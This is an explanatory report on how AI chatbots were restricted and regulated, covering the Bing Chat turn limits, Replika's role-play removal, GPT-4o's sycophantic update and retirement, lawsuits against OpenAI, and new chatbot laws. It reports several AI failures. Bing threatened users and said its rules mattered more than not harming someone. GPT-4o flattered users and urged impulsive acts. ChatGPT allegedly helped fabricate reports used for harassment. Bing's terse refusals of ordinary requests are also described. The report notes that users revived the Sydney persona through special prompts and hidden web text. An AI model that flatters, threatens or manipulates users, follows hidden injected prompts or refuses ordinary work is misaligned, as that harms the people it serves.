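Edelson PC alleges that a human reviewer made the opposite decision in a stalking case, restoring a man's account after OpenAI's system had flagged him in connection with mass-casualty weapons. ChatGPT then allegedly helped him produce false psychological reports to harass his former partner. These are a law firm's accounts of its own cases, and lawsuits arise when something has gone wrong, so they can't show how often reviewers make bad decisions.

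An alert also helps only if someone receives it. Mathias Habib's parents allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died and that nobody told them. However good the detector is, OpenAI's alerts can't reach parents who never linked their account to their child's, unless the company contacts them without their prior agreement.

Courts have yet to decide the facts in the Raine case. In January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered California courts to handle it together with similar lawsuits against OpenAI. The group has 13 cases according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), but 12 according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), which adds that the judge put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week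 of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco on 14 October, including the Habib family's, and expect them to join the group. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day, accusing it among other things of making unfounded claims that its products were safe.

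## What happened when companies restricted chatbots already in use

The families suing OpenAI say that it restricted ChatGPT too little. Companies have also angered users by restricting chatbots that people already relied on, including Bing Chat, Replika and GPT-4o. Outsiders can compare what users wrote before and after these changes, but they lack a similar group of unaffected users because the companies changed nearly everyone's chatbot at once.

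### Bing Chat and the five-turn limit

Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat, a search chatbot built on an early version of GPT-4, on 7 February 2023. Within days, people were posting hostile and romantic replies from a persona called Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot. In a two-hour conversation with the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose, the chatbot said it loved him and insisted that he didn't love his spouse. When a user who had published the chatbot's secret instructions asked what it thought of him, it replied that its rules were more important than not harming him.

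On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* says the reason was that very long chats can confuse the model. It adds that the "vast majority" of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But 50 messages is probably 25 turns, so the share of conversations that a five-turn limit would cut short could be much larger than 1%.

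A limit on conversation length helps only if long chats are riskier per turn or if the limit makes people chat less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has 50 turns in a day. If every turn has a 0.1% chance of a hostile reply, the chance of getting at least one is about 5%, whether the turns are in one long chat or ten short ones. But if the chance is 0.01% for each of the first five turns in a chat and 0.2% for each later one, the chance of at least one hostile reply is about 9% in one long chat and 0.5% across ten short ones. Microsoft's explanation implies something like the second pattern, but the company published no rates.

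Bing also began ending chats when people asked about its feelings, and Microsoft reportedly rewrote the system prompt so that the chatbot would end conversations when it disagreed with the user. Tangermann writes in *Microsoft Has “Lobotomized” Its Rebellious Bing AI* that the chatbot answered almost anything beyond simple fact-checking with "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation." Users complained that its answers had become very short and that it was now nearly useless for coding. It still made factual errors, such as crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system.

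The word "lobotomized" suggests that Microsoft had damaged the model itself, but users couldn't know whether it had. A limit of five turns can't explain a short answer to the first question, so Microsoft must also have changed something else, possibly the system prompt, a filter or the weights. People later brought Sydney back with special prompts, and one website did it with hidden text, so the model could still produce the persona after Microsoft's changes.

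Microsoft started loosening the limits after four days. In a post that TipRanks reproduces, the company said that it had imposed them because of "a handful of cases" and that many users wanted longer chats back. The limits then rose in steps:

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
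| 2 June | 30 | 300 |

Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* and Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) cover the first two increases. Digital Trends (2023) reports that a Microsoft executive credited engineering progress for the increase in March. If hostile replies stayed rare as the limits rose, either the engineering had made the strict limits unnecessary or they had never been needed, and the public record is not enough to determine which.

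### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), the company responded by strengthening its age checks and removing erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users worldwide. Companions that had joined in with sexual messages now replied, "let's change the subject".

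*AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) collects users' complaints about Replika, including one from someone who said it kept sexualising them after they told it they were a minor. That is a good reason to keep the feature away from minors. Measuring how much harm the removal prevented would require counting such incidents before and after it, but the main study of the change measured users' reactions instead.

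De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Reddit communities about Replika in January and February 2023 and used automatic classifiers to score their tone. They also searched for phrases linked to mental health problems, such as "I want to die" and "I feel alone". The percentages for tone below come from their daily averages:

| | Before the removal | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
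| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts | 25% | 38% |
| Positive posts | 26% | 16% |
| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Negative posts did not rise similarly in the same weeks of 2022 or with another Replika update in June 2023, so the season and the usual complaints about updates are poor explanations. The researchers also read 100 of the posts the classifier had labelled sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 connected it to changes in the companion, and 40 described losing the companion altogether.

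The table doesn't show what share of users became distressed. The posts came from 3,784 people, about 0.15% of the 2.5 million active users cited in the paper. Posting also quadrupled, so some of the shift could have come from unhappy people who had rarely posted before, rather than from regular posters becoming unhappy. Even so, some people were clearly in trouble, and moderators began posting links to suicide prevention hotlines.

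De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this design can't establish causation, so they also ran an experiment. They asked 320 people who used AI companions to imagine an update to their app. The companion either stayed the same or became cold and rejecting, and some participants read that they could go back to the old version. They then rated how much they would mourn, from 0 to 100:

| | No option to go back | Option to go back |
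|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turned cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option reduced expected mourning for a cold companion by about 12 points, but most of it remained. It also raised expected mourning by about 8 points when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. These are guesses about an imaginary event, so the real effects could be larger or smaller.

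In another experiment, people expected to mourn slightly more if their companion merely became better at understanding language than if it stayed the same (21.4 compared with 13.9). Some people would probably dislike any noticeable change to a companion, so a safety restriction isn't responsible for all the distress that follows it.

On 24 March, Replika let users who had joined before 1 February, but not newer ones, restore their old companions. This is a reasonable way to limit distress, since newer users had never had the old companions and so couldn't miss them, but it also gives them back to any minors among the existing users unless the age checks identify them.

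### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The restrictions on Bing and Replika applied to behaviour that had been in the products for some time. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of finishing its rollout on 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

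OpenAI thinks several changes together caused the flattery, although each had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. The changes also seem to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's checks before launch didn't catch the model's sycophancy, which none of them tested for. In small trials, users seemed to like the new version, as we'd expect with a flattering chatbot. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions.

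Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. The next day it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Changing the system prompt was faster, as changes outside the model usually are, but restoring the old weights was almost as quick. The slow part is training a better model, which a company can avoid if it still has a version that worked.

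### The protests over GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. After protests under the hashtag #Keep4o, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One person wrote that they had lost a partner in their creative business without warning. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so these percentages describe a small group of committed protesters. People expressed similar feelings in other languages, and *The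 GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning.

Complaints in a broader sample seem less emotional. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) examined about 4,900 Reddit posts from a period when complaints about GPT-5 were common. About 27% of the posts complained about the new version, the removal of GPT-4o or missing conversations. By the paper's counts, roughly 30% of those complaints also involved emotional engagement, such as using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship. Most of these users may therefore have been annoyed that a product had gotten worse, rather than grieving.

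Lai also argues that taking away people's choice of model helped turn private complaints into a campaign about users' rights. That seems plausible, especially for people who had paid for access to several models. But the supporting analysis is based on word counts, and someone complaining about losing a choice is likely to mention a right to choose anyway. Lai rightly treats the result as an association.

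OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after announcing the date on 29 January. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That would be 800,000 of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had reported a few months earlier, but the number is probably lower because not everyone uses ChatGPT daily. The percentage also understates how many people wanted GPT-4o, because most users had no access to it after August.

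### Safer replies and broken attachments

People protesting about GPT-4o often said that its successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by sending the same scripted messages to three OpenAI models. The 14 scripts covered situations such as grief, loneliness and self-harm, and an automated judge scored 2,100 replies from 1 to 10:

| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
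|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy could easily be chance, but the other two differences probably aren't. The gap was widest in a script about a minor who self-harms, where GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that the judge thought should come from a professional.

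Keeman and Keeman's test doesn't show that users were wrong about the lost empathy, as they conclude. They ran GPT-5-mini, a small model in the GPT-5 family, through the developer API with a plain system prompt, so its replies may have differed from those in ChatGPT. A language model scored the replies and rated everything close to 9 for empathy, which leaves little room to detect the warmth that people missed. The finding about crises is more convincing because it matches what the clinicians found when they compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o for OpenAI.

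The replacement could have made conversations safer and improved the crisis score while still hurting people who were attached to the old model. Their grief isn't evidence that the old model was good for them. A fair comparison would follow the same users for months, including those who never posted about the change. Public posts are biased towards the losses, because people notice when a companion disappears but can't tell when the change has prevented a crisis.

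### Notice and reversal

The companies gave users very little warning, and they partly or fully reversed most of the changes:

| Change | Notice to users | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Bing's limits, February 2023 | Same day | First loosened after 4 days |
| Replika's removal of erotic role-play, February 2023 | None | Restored to existing users after 7 weeks |
| GPT-4o's flattering update, April 2025 | None | Withdrawn within days |
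| GPT-4o's removal, August 2025 | Same day | Restored to paying users within days |
| GPT-4o's retirement, February 2026 | 15 days | Not reversed by August 2026 |

Advance notice helps most when people have built their work around a model and need time to move to another. It may help less when people are attached to the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes users revolting over the final retirement of GPT-4o despite two weeks' warning. We can't tell whether the warning made their distress milder, because everyone who lost the model at that point had received it.

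Advance notice also carries a safety risk, because it keeps the old behaviour available for longer. Two weeks' warning before withdrawing the flattering update would have exposed hundreds of millions of people to it for that much longer. In a case like that, a company should act at once and explain afterwards. But the company chooses the date of a planned retirement and could easily announce it months ahead.

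A company that withdraws a behaviour early will also probably hurt fewer people, because they have had less time to build a routine or a relationship around it. People had the flattering version for only a few days, whereas GPT-4o had been available for 15 months before OpenAI first removed it.

A replacement can also be short-lived. OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o partly by citing the improved personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and new settings for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, so users who had adapted to GPT-5.1 had to adapt again.

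### Working out what changed from outside

A chatbot may start changing the subject because its maker added a filter or trained the model to do it, as with BlenderBot. We therefore can't tell from Replika's "let's change the subject" which method the company used, or from complaints about it whether filters upset people more than training does.

Even experts can misidentify why a chatbot's behavior changed. While people were still trying to explain ChatGPT's flattery, MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed to a system prompt change as a possible cause. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback, and its longer account a few days later attributed it to the combination of training changes. The prompt may have contributed, but OpenAI had also edited it to reduce the flattery, so someone comparing the old and new prompts could have mistaken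 part of the fix for the cause.

Users can't always be sure which model they are talking to. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that in September 2025 OpenAI began rerouting sensitive conversations to another model, even for people who had selected GPT-4o. Someone who found GPT-4o suddenly cold might have been reading another model's replies. A Reddit user paraphrased in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) complained that ChatGPT ignored the choice of model and used whatever it felt like.

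The interface occasionally shows that a restriction comes from a control outside the model. In February 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar posted a recording in which Bing threatened him and then deleted the message. A model can't delete text that is already on the screen, so some control outside it must have done so.

Researchers can learn more by sending the same prompts every month to a fixed version of a model, which some companies offer to developers. If its answers stay the same while the public chatbot's change, the cause must be a different model or something outside the weights. But Wu found that OpenAI has never offered a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o. The newest fixed copy dates from November 2024, and in February 2026 the company removed the developer version that had tracked ChatGPT, so outsiders can no longer test the model that people were protesting about.

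The timing of restrictions also makes their effect hard to measure. Companies tend to act after a burst of bad publicity, when many people are trying to provoke the chatbot. Reports of bad behaviour would probably fall as the novelty wore off, even if the company did nothing, so a simple before-and-after comparison is likely to overstate the restriction's effect.

Companies themselves can do much better, because they can test a change on a random group of users first. OpenAI did this in April 2025 and still made the wrong decision, mainly because it measured whether people liked the replies and not whether the replies were good for them. It had also tested many of the adjustments separately, although the problem seems to have come from combining them. To learn what one restriction does, a company would have to change only that restriction for the random group and measure harm as well as satisfaction.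 It would then need to test all the changes together in the same way before releasing them to everyone.

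## What laws require of chatbot providers

Microsoft, Replika and OpenAI decided for themselves when to restrict their chatbots, and could back down when users complained. They can't back down from a restriction that the law requires. Lawmakers have started to write such requirements, mostly for companion chatbots and for users under 18. In December 2026, these were the main ones:

| Law | Whom it covers | Start date | Maximum penalty | Main duties |
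|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Article 47 | AI companions, for users of any age | 5 November 2025 | $15,000 per day | Notices, detection of suicidal talk, crisis referrals |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | 1 January 2026 | Injured users can claim $1,000 per violation, or their actual losses if higher | Notices, crisis protocol, break reminders for minors |
| China's interim measures | Human-like interaction services | 15 July 2026 | Providers are liable for breaches | User identification, easy exit, limits on behaviour |
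| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI systems that deal directly with people | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) | Notice that the user is dealing with AI |
| New York Article 48 | Most chatbots | 1 January 2027 | $25,000 per violation | Age checks, twelve banned features for minors |
| California SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Companion chatbots, mainly those open to minors | 1 January 2027, most duties from 1 July | $15,000 per affected child | Age checks, time limits, crisis protocol, output limits, audits |
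| US GUARD Act | AI chatbots, especially companions | Still a bill | Criminal penalties over sexual content for minors | Age checks, notices, ban on companions for minors |

### Notices and crisis protocols

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition depends on what the chatbot can do rather than how the company sells it, it probably covers ChatGPT as well as Replika. It excludes customer service bots, game characters that only discuss the game, and simple voice assistants.

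The provider must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. It also needs a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content, including referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. If the provider knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person and should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

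New York's Article 47 has a narrower definition. According to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), a chatbot is an AI companion only if it remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. On a literal reading, a company could avoid the law by training its chatbot never to ask such questions. Covered providers must give every user, not only minors, a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that.

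Both states require some detection of suicidal talk, but neither specifies how accurate it must be. New York requires "reasonable efforts", which could mean anything from a list of keywords to a model that reads the whole conversation. The New York law mentions sentiment analysis only in describing the systems it covers. Neither law requires a company to end a chat because the user sounds upset.

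The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also requires companies to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, but its definition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. This duty therefore does not cover a classifier that detects distress in typed messages.

China's internet regulator and four other agencies published rules for AI companion services in April 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Article 19 requires a convenient way to leave the service (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The rules also limit how the models behave and make providers liable for breaches (Duball, *China's regulation on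 AI companions takes force*).

Congress has moved more slowly than the states. The GUARD Act passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in April 2026 and was waiting for a full Senate vote in June (Tulfo and Liu, 2026, *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*). Other federal bills would require parental controls, stop companies from training models on minors' personal data, or stop chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals. Meanwhile, state lawmakers had introduced 464 bills since 2025 on chatbot safeguards and the use of AI in health care.

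### The stricter laws for 2027

California's Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, requires companies either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections for children, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Those protections include a limit of one hour per session and two hours per day, which only a parent can change. A company that doesn't check ages would have to impose the limit on adults too, so most companies will probably check. A company that bans minors, as Character.AI did, avoids most of the other duties.

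The time limits replace SB 243's break reminder, which a minor would never see if every session ended after an hour. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors without giving a later date for the deletion. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) confirms that Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of its new duties start on 1 July. So there may be no requirement in California to show minors break reminders in the first half of 2027, though companies could easily keep them.

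If a company finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent with a linked account or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline. The bill's June draft was stricter and required default notifications to linked parents within 12 hours if there was a substantial risk of any serious harm the bill covered, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

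The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from doing fourteen things with a child. These include expressing romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming to have emotions, and using excessive flattery.

New York's Article 48, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers nearly any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, which closes the loophole in Article 47. The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) warns health companies that the law covers even products that aren't marketed as companions. Companies may not give minors a chatbot that flatters them, offers personal opinions or implies that it has a relationship with them. They must check any user's age before offering these features, and they can't rely on the user's own claim to be an adult.

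The New York law doesn't limit the duty to "reasonable measures", so a company might break it with a single flattering reply. No safeguard can prevent every such reply. A company could argue that one stray reply isn't a "design feature", the term the law uses, but relying on that argument would be risky. If each reply counted as a separate violation, 1,000 flattering replies could cost the company $25 million.

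Article 47's penalty of $15,000 per day adds up to at most about $5.5 million a year for one continuing violation, regardless of how many people use the chatbot. That would be a serious expense for a small companion app but a minor one for OpenAI. Under Adam's Law, by contrast, one negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could cost up to $500 million, so the incentive to comply grows with the number of children affected.

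One of New York's bans could make a chatbot less safe. A chatbot may not use information about a minor's mental health from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago, and the law has no exception for safety. OpenAI's safety summaries, which record signs of danger in one conversation for use in later ones, seem to use information in the way the ban prohibits. California avoids this problem by exempting information needed to keep the child safe. New York's attorney general can write regulations to carry out the law, and this should be one of the first points they clarify.

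### Do legislators favour controls they can see?

We might expect legislators to prefer notices, age checks and time limits, because inspectors can test these from outside but can't see how a company trained its model. For example, an inspector can check a three-hour reminder with a test account and a clock. The first laws in New York and California fit this idea fairly well, since most of their duties concern notices and crisis referrals. Another California law, from 2026, also fits because it imposes a ban, which is easy to inspect. It prohibits toys containing chatbots for children under 16 for four years, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026).

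But California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a different reason for preferring the lighter approach. In October 2025 he vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). In his veto message, which appears in a California Legislature analysis, he said he wanted to protect children without effectively banning the technology, and promised to build on SB 243. His worry was reasonable, because no company could have guaranteed how its chatbot would behave.

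Politics could also explain the choice of measures. In early 2026, OpenAI worked with Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the vetoed bill, on a ballot measure. They dropped it after other child safety groups objected, but Adam's Law builds on its framework. Companies are more likely to support duties they already know how to meet, whether or not an inspector can check compliance.

The 2026 laws are the main evidence against the hypothesis. Nine of the twelve features that New York bans are defined by what the chatbot writes, and California has its own list of fourteen. In the Associated Press article *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, describes a shift from disclosures and crisis protocols to rules about how chatbots are designed and how they operate.

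Companies can choose how to comply with these bans. To stop flattery, a company could train the model differently, edit the system prompt, or have a classifier reject flattering drafts. Many will probably start with the system prompt because it is the quickest to change. None of the American laws in the table requires retraining for safety. The closest provision, in Article 48, lets the attorney general seek the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data, but it mainly protects privacy.

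An inspector can also test outputs from outside, although this takes more work than checking for a fixed notice, where one test is enough to show that it is missing. If a chatbot flatters users in 1% of its replies, an inspector who sends 100 test prompts has a 37% chance of finding no flattery, and would need to send about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding some. That is still feasible, since Common Sense Media sent far more to test ChatGPT for Teens.

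California's Adam's Law also requires companies to have an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. The auditor's report must describe how the company tested whether its safeguards work. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the state is creating a registry of AI auditors. Companies with under $500 million in annual revenue, probably including the makers of most specialised companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

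Visibility may help explain the first laws, but it explains the later ones poorly. Legislators now regulate what chatbots write to children and let companies decide whether to comply by changing the model or by adding controls around it.

### Enforcement and legal challenges

The biggest enforcement actions so far rely on older laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging among other things that a gunman had sought advice from ChatGPT before a shooting at Florida State University. The eight attorneys general who sued in October each filed in their own state's courts, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). The attorneys general allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. Consumer protection law bans deceptive practices in every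 industry, so the states didn't need a chatbot statute to bring these claims.

By January 2026, 42 attorneys general had warned companies in a letter that "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot outputs might violate consumer protection and children's privacy laws, according to Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny*. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had also opened an inquiry into chatbots.

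The bans on outputs are more open to constitutional challenge than the crisis protocols, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's words count as speech. In May 2025, the federal judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined to treat them as protected speech at that early stage, and the case settled before a higher court could decide.

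Companies could also argue that the wording is too vague, since people have to be able to tell what a law forbids. Gluck points out that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, and that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. For example, "That's a great question" might be flattery or just politeness. The industry group Tech:NYC also objects to the vague language, according to Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026).

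The Business Council of New York State argues in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the bill would effectively ban minors from useful tools. That seems exaggerated for the final text, because a chatbot can help with algebra without flattering anyone or claiming to be a friend. The council also complains that the bill requires age checks even though it defines a minor as someone the company *knows* is under 18. The two rules are compatible, since a company has to check a user's age and also act on anything else it knows.

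Age checks also raise a privacy problem, which New York tries to limit. Companies must offer at least one method that either doesn't need a government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and they must delete the information immediately after the check. OpenAI's contractor, Persona, keeps images for up to seven days, which would probably have to change in New York.

### Measuring the effects

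Neither Article 48 nor Adam's Law had taken effect by December 2026, so nobody can have measured their results yet. SB 243 doesn't require companies to send the state their first annual reports until after 1 July 2027. Those reports will give the number of crisis referrals, which is a weak measure of success. If a company's referrals rise from 1 million to 1.5 million, it might have more users in distress, more users overall, or a detector that raises more false alarms.

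The audits under Adam's Law could be more informative, but the public will see only high-level summaries. The final law dropped a provision in the June draft that would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data.

For the first six months of 2027, New York's bans on outputs will apply while most of California's won't. Researchers could send the same prompts from teenage accounts in both states, before and after each law starts, to see whether the replies change. If companies apply New York's rules across the country, the replies won't differ between the two states, and researchers would have to compare them with replies from before January 2027.

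## Is heavy restriction necessary or excessive?

The new laws in New York and California let companies decide most of what adults can ask a chatbot for, and people disagree about how much it should refuse.

### Four positions

The most restrictive position is to limit the model for everyone, because people will get past the controls around it or remove them. O'Brien and colleagues' work on filtering biology out of training data supports this for models that anyone can download. OpenAI's well-being advisers took a similar view of erotica. They opposed adult mode partly because they thought minors would inevitably get round the age checks.

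Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, defends keeping the model's abilities broad and limiting who can use them. He writes that by default, ChatGPT shouldn't flirt much or explain how to commit suicide. If an adult asks, it should flirt or help write a story that depicts a suicide, but it should do neither for teenagers.

OpenAI and Anthropic use both controls around the chatbot and changes to the model to guard against requests for help with weapons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that monitors can't replace good training.

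Jacob Mchangama, who directs the think tank The Future of Free Speech, would accept more offensive output for the sake of free expression. In *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, an essay for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, he calls his approach "User Empowerment" and the alternative "Preemptive Safetyism". He argues that harm comes from how people use a chatbot, so the law should ban using one for fraud or harassment but let chatbots discuss controversial politics.

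Among large companies, xAI has come closest to this position. *That Violates My Policies* (The Future of Free Speech, 2025), a study of eight companies' chatbots, found that only xAI had no rule against hate speech or disinformation. xAI's terms simply warned users that they might encounter coarse language, crude humour, sexual situations or violence.

A company can hold different positions on different harms. In his essay, Altman supports letting adults flirt with ChatGPT, but also letting human reviewers see conversations that threaten someone's life. The need for heavy restriction is therefore better judged for each harm than for chatbots in general.

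### When outside controls would be enough

The argument that a company can rely on outside controls and leave the model alone needs four premises:

1. The company keeps the weights, so nobody else can remove the controls.
2. The detector catches enough of the harmful cases.
3. The detector's mistakes fall on few people.
4. People can recover from any harm that gets through.

If all four premises are true, also changing the model would prevent little further harm, while any loss of usefulness would affect every user. Strength in one premise can also partly make up for weakness in another. For example, a mediocre detector may be good enough if the harm it misses is easy to undo, but not if each miss could kill someone.

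The first premise depends on the product, so it is equally true or false for every harm. It fails for any model with public weights. Keeping the weights private isn't quite enough either, because traffic can bypass the filter, as Anthropic's contractor chats did. The other premises depend on the harm:

| Premise | Insult | Erotic story | Suicidal teenager | Weapons instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
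| Detection is good enough | Doubtful, since people disagree about what is offensive | Doubtful, since age checks miss many minors | For explicit statements, but less so for a slow decline | Mostly, though expert testers have beaten it |
| Errors fall on few people | No, and some dialects get more of them | No, possibly millions | Depends on the response | Yes, but they fall heavily on biologists |
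| The harm is reversible | Usually | Disputed | No | No |

Insults are the easiest case. Someone who asks a chatbot to mock their CV gets what they wanted, so there may be no harm to prevent. If the chatbot insults people unprompted, as Bing Chat did, a filter can discard the reply, and the occasional miss does little lasting damage, so controls outside the model are probably enough. Training the model not to attack its users is still worthwhile because hardly anyone wants that behaviour. The training would have to target hostility towards the user, since training against rude words could repeat the problems that older toxicity filters had with dialect.

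For an erotic story, the detector has to identify the reader's age as well as the content. If the reported 12% miss rate is right, millions of minors would get the adult version, so the argument holds only if age checks are much better or the story does teenagers little harm. OpenAI also couldn't leave the model unchanged, because its earlier safety training interfered with writing erotica.

The argument fails for a suicidal teenager because even an excellent detector can only block a bad reply. Unless the company ends the chat, the model still has to write a good one, and Claude improved in long conversations about suicide mostly through training. Outside controls are still useful as a backup when a cover story has fooled the chatbot.

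Detection works best on weapons instructions, so a company that keeps its weights private could get most of its protection from a filter. But one failure could kill thousands of people, so it is reasonable to train the model to refuse as well.

We can estimate how bad a harm must be to justify changing the model as well as using a filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has a million conversations in a week and 10 harmful replies get past its filter. Extra refusal training would stop 5 of them but would also make the model refuse 1% of harmless requests, or about 10,000. The training is worthwhile only if one harmful reply is more than 2,000 times as bad as one wrongful refusal, which is true of instructions that help someone kill themselves but not of an insult.

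Better training can make restriction easier to justify. If the same training wrongly refused only 0.1% of harmless requests, the harm would need to be only 200 times as bad as a wrongful refusal to justify it. Changing the model can also restrict people less than an outside control does. For example, OpenAI's safe-completion training allows a partial answer where a gate may block the whole conversation.

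### The argument from catastrophe

The case for heavy restriction is strongest when the harm is severe and permanent. No filter catches everything, and a single successful attack with a biological weapon would do more harm than refusing a huge number of questions. The company should therefore restrict the model itself as well as filtering, even if many harmless users don't get answers.

This reasoning is convincing for weapons, but it can also justify excessive restrictions. In the example above, the company could stop all 10 harmful replies by shutting the chatbot down, but this would block about 100,000 harmless conversations for each harmful reply prevented. Anyone who thinks a weapons attack is a million times as bad as a refused question would then have to support the shutdown, along with almost any smaller restriction that helps prevent an attack.

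The company should judge each restriction by how much more harm it prevents than the next less restrictive option, rather than by comparing it with doing nothing. For example, refusing all questions about virology might stop one more attack than a good filter does, but refusing to discuss transgender athletes would not stop any.

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, applied a similar test from human rights law to companies' rules. Under that test, a restriction on speech must have a legitimate aim, be the least intrusive way to achieve it, and be proportionate. The think tank acknowledges that human rights law doesn't bind companies, but the test is a sensible way to keep the fear of a catastrophe from justifying unrelated rules.

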